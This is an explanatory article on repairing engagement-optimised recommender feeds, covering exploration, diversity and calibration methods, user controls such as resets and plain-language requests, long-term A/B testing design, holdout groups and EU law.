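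However, "satisfaction" in that study means immediate signals such as clicks or ratings. The language model also reads notes on past sessions, and notes from sessions with a higher total reward are more likely to be selected. At a preference strength of 0.1, a session with 30 clicks is 7.4 times as likely to supply a note as one with 10. A platform using this method to repair its recommender would need a better reward, or the language model would learn from the sessions that users found hardest to stop.

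### A mix of popular and niche items

Besbes and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask what exploration costs. It makes these assumptions:

- The platform recommends two items at a time, and the person picks one or neither.
- Every item is either popular or niche. Popular items have an average value of 1 to everyone in the paper's main example.
- A fraction p of people are fans of niche items and value them at (1 − p)/p. Everyone else values them at −1, so their average value across all users is zero, the same as picking neither.
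- Value varies randomly from item to item, and people always pick whatever they value most at that moment.
- Tastes never change, and nobody gets bored.

If two items have average values V₁ and V₂, then

chance of picking something = (e^V₁ + e^V₂) / (1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

average utility = ln(1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

If 1% of people are fans, they value niche items at 99, which gives these results.

| List | Chance of picking something | Average utility |
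| --- | --- | --- |
| Two popular items, any user | 84.5% | 1.86 |
| One of each, not a fan | 75.5% | 1.41 |
| One of each, a fan | Almost 100% | 99 |

A mixed list makes a fan of niche items more than 50 times better off, but their engagement rises by only about 15 percentage points, because engagement counts each pick equally, however much the person values it. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items.

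The paper's alternative, PEAR, starts everyone on mixed lists. After each choice, it updates the probability that the person is a fan, and switches to showing two popular items if that probability falls below p. Fans almost always pick the niche item, so one refusal almost rules out that the person is a fan. Others pick it only 9% of the time, so by the paper's formulas they see about 1.1 mixed lists on average.

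The next table compares PEAR with always showing popular items, in the limit where fans become very rare. The discount factor is how much the platform values each future recommendation relative to the one before it.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

As the discount factor approaches 1, PEAR's engagement comes close to the highest possible, and its utility comes close to that of a system that knew from the start who the fans were. The conflict with engagement can disappear. At a discount factor of 0.99, the formulas imply that PEAR also produces more engagement if more than about 0.6% of people are fans.

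PEAR requires an estimate of how many people like niche items and how much they value them. A second procedure, DICE, requires neither. It shows each person mixed lists for a fixed number of rounds, then shows only the type of item they picked more often. In simulations with a smoother spread of tastes, DICE also raised utility substantially with little loss of engagement when few people liked niche items and the platform planned far ahead.

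These large gains depend on rarer fans being more passionate. A 1% minority that gains 99 raises the average by about 1, and so does a 0.1% minority that gains 999. If the 1% valued niche items at 5, finding them would raise average utility by less than 2%.

The loss stays small only if people reveal their tastes in a single choice. Viewers who click on 10% of cooking videos and 9% of gardening videos reveal far less. A real catalogue also has hundreds of niche topics, and each would need its own trial. Besbes and colleagues leave this case for future work. Another problem with using DICE as a repair is that, after its trial period, it shows each person only one type of item and never checks their tastes again.

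### Re-ranking a list for variety

Exploration helps the system learn what people like, while diversity re-ranking keeps the items in a single list from being too similar. The server fills the list one slot at a time and lowers the scores of items that resemble those it has already picked, much as X does with repeated authors. In this example, a clip's score drops by 0.2 for each earlier pick on the same topic.

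| Clip | Original score | Score for slot 2 | Score for slot 3 | Score for slot 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking A | 0.90 (picked) | | | |
| Cooking B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.65 (picked) | |
| Cooking C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Football | 0.75 | 0.75 (picked) | | |
| Gardening | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 (picked) |

Sorting by score alone would have produced three cooking clips and one football clip. The new list has two cooking clips, one football clip and one gardening clip, and its total score is 6% lower. If repetition bores viewers and the original scores ignore this, the real loss is smaller.

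The penalty doesn't depend on how much gardening this person wants. A political clip with a score of 0.60 would have tied for the last slot, even for someone who watches gardening four times as often as politics. A very large penalty would push everyone towards the same even mix of topics.

### Calibration needs the right target

Calibration gives each person's list its own target mix. Harald Steck's *Calibrated recommendations* (2018) is the usual reference. The server looks for the list with the highest value of

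(1 − λ) × total item score − λ × Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is topic i's target share, qᵢ is its share of the list, and λ sets the importance of matching the target. The sum is zero when the two mixes are identical and grows as they diverge. If a topic is missing from the list, its share has to be replaced by a small positive number, or the penalty would be infinite. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the server starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the item that improves the total most.

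Everything depends on where the target comes from. The viewer whose habits changed between March and June would get these lists of 20 videos.

| Target | Cooking | Football | Gardening | Politics | Effective number of topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June's viewing | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| March's viewing | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |

With June as the target, the narrowed list has a penalty of zero. Calibration keeps gardening from disappearing altogether, but it also preserves the loss since March. The same list has a penalty of 0.10 if the target is March, and the server can lower that penalty by changing the list.

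A target based on recent clicks can reduce variety further. In the two-topic example, the feed was perfectly calibrated to the previous day's clicks, and cooking still took it over.

An earlier period is a better target if the team knows the feed was healthy then, but people may have changed since, and new users have no earlier period. Stated interests are more current, but few people state any. Exploration can provide a target for everyone if the team uses response rates instead of counts. Using rates would keep the two-topic feed at about 53 to 47.

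A cautious team could combine these sources. It might raise gardening from two to three of every 20 videos, then to four only if survey answers do not get worse. It would also have to reserve places for gardening at the retrieval stage.

### What a reset deletes

Platforms also let people change their own feeds. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) announced a button that clears a person's recommendations in Explore, Reels and Feed. Instagram then starts personalising again based on the posts and accounts the person interacts with.

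The reset keeps the accounts that the person follows, though Instagram lets them review the list and unfollow some. Morris (2024) reported in *Instagram feed filled with junk?* that the reset does not delete the person's data from the app or change how Instagram serves ads. According to *How to reset Instagram recommendations and get a fresh feed*, from the how-to site TechWiser, it also erases the record of which posts the person marked "Not interested". If so, a reset removes deliberate corrections along with accidental clicks.

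One person's reset doesn't change the ranking formula or the model that everyone shares, so the loop that narrowed the feed starts again. A few chance clicks could even start it from a topic the person likes less. For the viewer who liked gardening in March, a reset also stops Instagram from using the evidence from March, which would have made the best target for a repair. Resetting makes most sense for people whose old interests no longer reflect what they want, or who want to get rid of their current feed quickly.

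European law doesn't generally require a full reset. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer an option that doesn't use profiling (Trattner, 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*). The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete, permanent resets, but the guidelines are voluntary.

### Topic controls and plain-language requests

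Topic controls allow smaller corrections. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" panel lets people add or remove interest categories and look at sample videos for each, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. Instagram launched the panel for Reels in December 2025 and extended it to Feed and Explore in June 2026.

On October 13, 2026, Facebook began accepting instructions in people's own words. People can add or remove topics or type a request to a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). When someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked. Meta says that large language models interpret the context and intent of a request and that recommendations change within the same session (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control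 over recommendations*).

*CTRL-Rec*, the research method mentioned earlier, shows how a recommender can apply such requests at scale. It adds one term to the ordinary ranking formula:

score = ordinary score + w × v

Here v is how well an item fits the person's request, and w is the weight of the request. A language model could judge v for each item, but not for billions of items every time someone typed a sentence. The researchers therefore did the expensive work in advance:

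1. A language model wrote film requests that users of MovieLens, the public set of film ratings, might make. They ranged from one-off wishes to long-term goals.
2. Another language model scored how well randomly chosen films fitted them, which produced 220,000 examples.
3. The researchers trained two embedding models, one for requests and one for films, so that multiplying the two embeddings together approximates the language model's score.

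Platforms use this same two-tower design for retrieval, so a new request needs only one new embedding and can bring in items that the ordinary system would not have fetched.

The researchers ranked all films separately by the ordinary score and by v, then combined the ranks. This worked better than combining the raw scores, probably because the two scores have very different distributions.

They also tested the method on 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each person spent eight minutes looking for ideal recommendations with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus written requests. The written requests helped people reach unfamiliar items, which is a major aim of a repair.

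| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Sense of control (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Films the person had already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Films the person marked as interesting | 14% | 16% |

The last difference was not statistically significant. The participants were film enthusiasts, some of whom knew the researchers personally, and a single session can't show whether anyone's viewing stayed broader. The method also can't yet handle requests about a whole feed, such as half of one type and half of another, which is the kind of request a person who wants March's mix back would make.

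People can ask only for things they know they are missing. One participant got round this by being deliberately vague, explaining, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want." But requests can't reveal tastes people haven't acquired yet, so exploration is still necessary.

### When a request conflicts with later behaviour

Suppose someone asks for less celebrity gossip and more gardening, then keeps clicking on gossip. With CTRL-Rec's formula and a weight of 0.3, the outcome might look like this.

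| Clip | Fit with the request | Ordinary score, before and after the clicks | Total, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Celebrity gossip | 0.1 | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.73 |
| Gardening lecture | 0.9 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.67 → 0.67 |

The person's request ranks the lecture first, but a few clicks on the gossip move it back above the lecture, even though the person hasn't withdrawn the request and the system still includes it in every score. The request's weight would have to rise above 0.375 to keep the lecture first. A strict filter would exclude the gossip however often the person clicked on it.

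Facebook's new controls raise this problem because Meta combines people's instructions with its existing signals, as Trattner points out. Other controls are weak or temporary by design. TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, a public request to the algorithm lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Meta said the "Show more" and "Show less" buttons on reels changed scores only temporarily, Social Media Today reported.

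Three days suits someone who wants to follow a tournament, but someone trying to stop watching gossip may lose the protection just as they need it. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the request comes from the reflective self and many of the clicks come from the impulsive one, so letting clicks override requests gives control back to the impulsive self, which caused the problem.

There is also a case for flexibility, because people change their minds without updating their settings, and a system can misread a request or mislabel a video. Trattner proposes that "show less" could adapt to later behaviour, but an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the person changes it. Reading one related article, for example, should not cancel a month's pause. Keeping the pause in place seems the better default, because a person can easily lift a pause they no longer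 want but may not notice that one has expired. Trattner also wants platforms to say what will replace the missing content, and to leave searches and followed accounts unaffected.

### Few people use the controls

Even a well-designed control repairs only the feeds of people who use it. Cunningham and colleagues put the use of most ranking controls at a few per cent of users, and cite a 2022 estimate that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of the algorithmic feed.

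Suppose 3% of people use a control, and it restores their viewing from June's 2.8 effective topics to March's 3.6. The average across all users would rise by 0.024, to about 2.82. Even a tenfold increase in use, the most that any platform at the workshop had achieved, would raise the average only to 3.04. Most people's viewing would be as narrow as before, and the shared model would still learn mainly from that viewing.

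The people who use feed controls may not be the ones who most need them. People have to notice that their feed has narrowed before they ask for something different, and someone who has seen only cooking videos for months may assume that the app has nothing else.

Letting users state their preferences in conversation could raise these numbers, because saying "more gardening, less gossip" is easier than finding those options in a menu. Some of the workshop's participants hoped that an AI assistant would help, but they doubted that people who rarely tap a button would write whole sentences.

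Requests could also help people who never make one, if the platform used them as training data. If many people with cooking-heavy feeds ask for gardening, the platform could show a little gardening content to similar people and check their survey answers. The few people who write requests are not a random sample, so the platform should use their requests to decide what to test, rather than as a new target for everyone.

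## Testing whether the repair worked

A repair can reduce engagement in its first few weeks and still bring people back more often over a year. A feed with less clickbait loses clicks at once, but people need time to learn that it is more worth opening. A company that judges the repair by an ordinary two-week test may undo it before the benefit appears.

Suppose a ranker starts demoting clickbait. Watch time falls by 1% immediately, but growing trust in the feed eventually adds 2%. Half of that gain arrives in the first month, half of the rest in the second, and so on.

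| Day of the test | Share of the gain that has arrived | Net change in watch time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 15% | −0.70% |
| 14 | 28% | −0.45% |
| 30 | 50% | 0 |
| 90 | 88% | +0.75% |

A delay of this length is realistic. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants said that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to have half its final effect on daily active users.

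### Two reversals at Facebook and YouTube

The results of Facebook's test with fewer quality terms, mentioned earlier, took much longer to reverse. The company called the randomly chosen users in this test the "minimal integrity holdout". After one month, they were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active. A team that looked only at the first month would have concluded that the quality terms were reducing activity.

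The public evidence for this case is thin. The one-month result comes from a 2019 internal document, and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite both, give no figure for the later decline, no group size and no margin of error. Facebook probably changed its quality terms during those two years, so the two results probably reflect different sets of terms.

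In 2015, YouTube noticed sensationalist, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group, according to Cristos Goodrow, who ran YouTube's recommendations and is quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr. A 2021 YouTube post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, reports a 0.5% gain over two and a half months and leaves out the initial fall.

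The two accounts are compatible, but both come from Goodrow, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Neither includes a sample size or margin of error. The result also concerns watch time, not satisfaction.

### YouTube's move to watch time

YouTube's 2012 switch from clicks towards watch time is less clearly a reversal. Cunningham and colleagues credit the switch with raising retention in the long run. The old system had rewarded misleading thumbnails. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), someone looking for footage of a fight might click on several videos of people talking about it, and the system counted every click as a success.

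YouTube launched the change on March 15, 2012, and views fell by about 20% in a day. Goodrow told Business Insider that just as many people were visiting the site and that watch time was rising significantly. YouTube wrote in a post that year that watch time had increased immediately. If so, views and watch time moved in opposite directions from the start and neither reversed later, so a longer test that still counted only views might have led to the same wrong decision as a short one.

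Other reports from the time fit this account less well. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time on the site had also fallen and that views had been declining since January. It put the average time per video at 3.95 minutes, up from 3.39 in January. If views fell by 20% over the same period, total watch time would have fallen by about 7%. Business Insider reports a rise from one minute to four over a year, which would have more than tripled total watch time even with 20% fewer views.

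YouTube could measure its own watch time, whereas Softpedia seems to have inferred a fall in watch time from the drop in views, so YouTube is probably right about which way it moved. YouTube later wrote that experiments with the same change in search produced "less clicking, more watching". But none of these accounts includes a figure for retention, the outcome that was supposed to justify the change.

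### How often short tests mislead

Most short tests show the correct direction of an effect. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers looked for experiments in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

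This is less reassuring for repairs, because the workshop's participants thought that reversals were more common when a company changed its signals of content quality or relevance, as many repairs do. Two months would also have been too short to show the decline in Facebook's holdout. Companies tend to stop experiments when early results look bad, so they rarely find out whether those results would have improved.

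Short tests can also favour the wrong kind of change. When Pinterest added badges that prompted people to open the app, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. When Facebook stopped sending its less relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. YouTube tested more varied homepage recommendations for over four months, and the resulting increase in daily viewers kept growing. A two-week test would have overrated the badges and underrated the other two changes.

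### Measuring how people change

A long test shows the total effect of a new feed but not whether people's habits have changed. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang developed a way to measure such changes in how people respond to ads on Google's search page (*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, 2015). People who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, which the researchers call ads blindness, while people who see good ones pay more attention.

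This learning is hard to see during a test because the immediate effect of showing different ads is much larger and varies with the season and with other changes to the system. The researchers therefore ran each study in three periods:

1. Both groups get the ordinary ads. Any difference at this point indicates a fault in the setup.
2. For about three months, one group gets the new ads.
3. Both groups get the ordinary ads again. Since they now see the same thing, any remaining difference comes from what people learned in the second period.

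The drawback is that the researchers learn the result only at the end. To track the learning as it happened, they added another group. Each day they picked different people from a large pool who otherwise saw the ordinary ads, and showed them the new ads for that day only. This group and the long-term group saw the same kind of ads each day and differed only in their past experience.

The following invented example applies the design to a repaired video feed and gives the average minutes watched per day.

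| Day | Ordinary feed | Repaired feed for one day | Repaired feed since the start | Learned effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 49.2 | +0.2 |
| 60 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 49.8 | +0.8 |
| 90 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 50.2 | +1.2 |

The repaired feed always reduces watch time by one minute for someone new to it. People who keep it gradually learn to watch more, and by day 90 this increase is larger than the initial drop.

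Google's groups approached a new stable level along similar curves, so the researchers could estimate a group's final level early. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove the learning. As a result, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years, which the researchers say benefited both users and the business. Each study took so long that they had few to learn from, and they found the effects of changing the page's design much harder to predict than the effects of changing the ads.

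The method needs some care with a recommender, because the system also learns from what people watch. After three months on a repaired feed, a viewer's embedding will reflect a different viewing history from that of someone in the control group. If the company then gives everyone the same ranking model, these viewers will still see different videos, and the remaining difference between the groups will combine a change in the people with a change in the system's data about them. Comparing how the groups respond to a small set of randomly chosen videos would help to separate these effects.

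The team also has to count everyone it originally assigned to each group, including those who leave. If 80 people watch for 60 minutes a day and 20 watch for 10, the average is 50 minutes. If a bad feed drives away all 20 light users, the average among those who remain rises to 60, even though total viewing has fallen. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) addresses this problem with a method that estimates the final effect on behaviour, the effect on how many people keep using the service, and the total value gained or lost along the way.

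### How many users a test needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs roughly this many users in each group:

n = 16 × (standard deviation / change to detect)²

Meta and Kuaishou reported retention gains of about 0.03% for Retentive Relevance and EASQ. If the standard deviation of sessions per user equals the mean, detecting a change that small takes 16 / 0.0003², or about 180 million users per group.

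Adjusting for data from before the test can reduce the number of people required, because much of the variation between people is stable. If r is the correlation between a person's sessions before and during the test, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r². The last column assumes r = 0.7.

| Change to detect | Users per group | Users per group after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
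| 0.03% | 180 million | 91 million |
| 0.1% | 16 million | 8 million |
| 0.5% | 640,000 | 330,000 |
| 2% | 40,000 | 20,000 |

Drawing new users every day, as Google did for its one-day group, also reduces noise. However, *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) recommends this only when experimenters don't need to detect learning effects, so daily redrawing can't replace a long-term group when testing a repair.

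When a test is too small to detect an effect reliably, any significant result tends to exaggerate the effect, because only unusually large estimates reach significance. A company should therefore be cautious about a tiny gain in retention that barely passes the threshold.

### What smaller services can measure

Few companies can put 180 million people in each group. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test that Pinterest ran in 2025 with about 12 million users per group. By the formula above, a test of that size could detect a change in sessions of about 0.12% without adjustment. Pinterest measured how often people returned to content they had already seen, which is more closely tied to the change being tested. Clicks on such content rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, and the gain was larger over seven days than on the same day.

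Smaller services can measure outcomes that a repair should change by several per cent, such as survey answers, "not interested" taps or the number of topics people watch. They can also test several parts of a repair together, because one large effect is much easier to detect than five small ones, although they then won't know which part worked.

*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a four-week test on the job-matching service Wantedly Visit, with only about 20,000 users in each group. The test compared a recommender that aimed to keep people on the service with one that aimed for as many matches as possible. The researchers measured how many users left, adjusting for 14 variables recorded before the test. They also checked whether employers were leaving, since a change that helps one side of the service could harm the other. A test of this size can detect a large change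 in how many people leave, but would probably miss changes as small as those Meta and Kuaishou reported.

A very small site can switch all its users back and forth between the old and repaired recommenders. Gwern, who publishes essays on a personal website, turned advertisements on and off for the whole site in randomly ordered two-day blocks for most of 2017, and estimated from about 250,000 visits that the ads reduced traffic by 9.7%. Switching the whole site captures effects that pass from one reader to another, such as people sharing fewer links. But the comparison can miss changes in readers' habits that take months to develop, because they carry over from one block to the next.

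### Effects on creators and other users

Experiments that split viewers into groups show little about how creators will respond. Suppose a repair cuts a misleading channel's views by 80% among users who receive it. If the test includes 1% of users, the channel loses 0.8% of its views, and its owner probably doesn't notice. After a full launch, the channel loses 80%, and the owner has to change the videos or give up. Goodrow recalled a creator who complained after the 2012 launch about having to go back to work and being unable to pay the mortgage.

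Creators' reactions could make a repair better or worse than the test suggested. Cunningham argues that promoting quality helps a platform keep good creators, most of whom post without expecting to be paid. But some creators will imitate whatever the new formula rewards, as happened after Facebook's 2018 overhaul.

Users in the two groups also affect each other. If people with the repaired feed write fewer angry replies, the control group gets fewer of them too, and the test will underestimate the benefit. The test may also underestimate any drop in use. Cunningham notes that comparisons of engagement-ranked and chronological feeds underestimate how much engagement ranking increases use. People with chronological feeds still get posts and comments from friends whose ranked feeds keep them active.

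The groups may also share a model. In a 10% test, a repaired ranker that trains on everyone's logs learns mostly from people who see the old feed, but after launch it learns from people's responses to its own recommendations. Giving each group a separate model trained only on that group's logs avoids this problem, but Sigerson and colleagues point out that each model then has less data, which can create new differences between the test and the launch.

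A platform can detect some of these effects by randomising something other than individual viewers. Google split the videos as well as the users in its exploration experiment, and the Wantedly test randomised recruiters, although some users may have seen recommendations from both versions. A platform can also launch a repair in a few countries and compare them with similar countries that don't have it. Creators whose audiences are mainly in the launch countries then have a reason to respond. But with only a few countries on each side, an election or a football tournament could easily distort the result.

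### A staged repair

The plan below combines these designs. Its percentages and times are examples, and a team should write down its own before seeing any results.

| Stage | Who gets the repaired feed | Minimum time | Reasons to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety check | 1% of users | Two weeks | Technical faults; a jump in reported bad experiences |
| Long test | 10% of users | Three months | Survey answers don't improve; daily users fall by more than 0.2% |
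| Regional launch | Everyone in a few countries | Three months | Good creators leave; new kinds of clickbait spread |
| Full launch | Everyone except the holdout groups | A year or more | The holdout group is more satisfied or returns more often |

The team expects clicks and watch time to fall in the short term, so such a fall is not a reason to stop. Setting a limit in advance on the acceptable loss of daily users prevents an argument about it later. If daily activity varies as much as sessions do in the earlier calculation, detecting a 0.2% fall takes about 4 million users per group.

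The main measure of success should be survey answers that the ranker does not use. YouTube, for example, keeps some viewers' ratings out of the training data for the model that predicts ratings. A repair team could go further and ask a question whose answers never affect the ranking, such as one about regret.

Checking test results frequently causes false alarms. If a team checks a result ten times during a test and stops as soon as it is significant at the 5% level, it will find an effect about 19% of the time when there is none. The team should therefore use stricter thresholds for early checks, except for faults that are obviously harming people.

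The team also needs to be able to return to the old model. A saved copy will be out of date within days, so the company has to keep training it in the background. Keeping a holdout group on the old model lets the team check that it works with live users. The team should also keep the old weights and any previous final layer or adapter. A rollback restores the ranking but not people's habits, creators' plans or the logs, so the team should label the records from each stage in case it later needs to exclude some of them.

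Monitoring must continue after launch because a repair can break. Fortune (2022) describes a report by The Verge that a bug in Facebook's ranking let objectionable posts into people's feeds for six months and increased views by as much as 30% worldwide. A Meta spokesperson denied that the bug had any meaningful long-term impact.

### How a repair wears off

A repair to the ranking formula changes only the lowest of the four levels of objectives described at the start. If the company still decides what to launch based on two weeks of engagement, later launches will gradually undo the repair.

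Suppose a repair raises satisfaction by 2%, and each later launch lowers it by 0.02%, the invented figure used earlier. At 500 launches a year, the gain is gone after 100 launches, or about ten weeks. If the standard deviation of survey answers equals their mean, detecting the loss from a single launch would take 400 million answers per group, which no company will collect. Detecting the combined 2% loss would take only 40,000 per group.

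A long-term holdout group makes this comparison possible. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes one that Facebook excludes from all its experimental changes. Similarly, Meta's *Integrity holdouts* describes how the company exempts a small subset of rule-breaking posts from immediate enforcement to get a baseline for judging its efforts.

A repaired platform would ideally have two holdout groups. One keeps the old ranking formula and shows whether the current feed is still better than the one before the repair. The other gets the repair but none of the later changes to the formula, and shows whether those changes are undoing the repair. With only the first group, a large gain from the repair could hide a steady loss from later changes. The models for both groups should continue to train on recent data, or the comparison will also measure how outdated they are. Because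 the first group may get a worse feed, the company should keep the holdouts small and move people out after a fixed time.

Surrogates can lose their predictive value in the same way. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it used to. The workshop's participants also warned that a surrogate learned from tests of notifications could be very misleading for tests of ranking.

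YouTube eventually had to correct its watch-time repair. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that "not all watchtime is equal", and gave the example of staying up late to watch random videos instead of learning a language. The company now also measures "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube would not say whether it had abandoned watch time as a measure of success.

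Staff targets matter as much as launch rules, because people will look for changes that meet them. In written questions to Facebook in 2021, a US senator cited testimony by Tristan Harris, a critic of the industry, that the company set its teams goals based on sessions and growth in weekly users. Harris also said Facebook had tried setting goals for social impact but soon gave up. Bickert (2021) replied for the company that its goals process aimed at "building the best app over the long term". A company could make that aim concrete by basing part of each team's yearly assessment on how satisfied users are compared with a holdout group.

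### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess, at least once a year, whether their services create serious risks, including risks to people's physical and mental wellbeing. The assessment must consider the design of their recommender systems. Platforms must also carry out an assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. If they find a serious risk, they must take reasonable and effective measures against it, which can include testing and adapting the recommender. Independent auditors check their compliance every year.

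When the European Commission decides that a recommender's design breaks these rules, it can order the company to fix the design within a reasonable period. The company must then submit a plan and commit to an independent audit of whether it carried out the plan. The law does not require a particular ranking formula, a holdout group or a minimum test length. A company could therefore offer two weeks of engagement data as evidence that its redesign works, and it would be up to the auditors and the Commission to ask for survey answers and results from later months.
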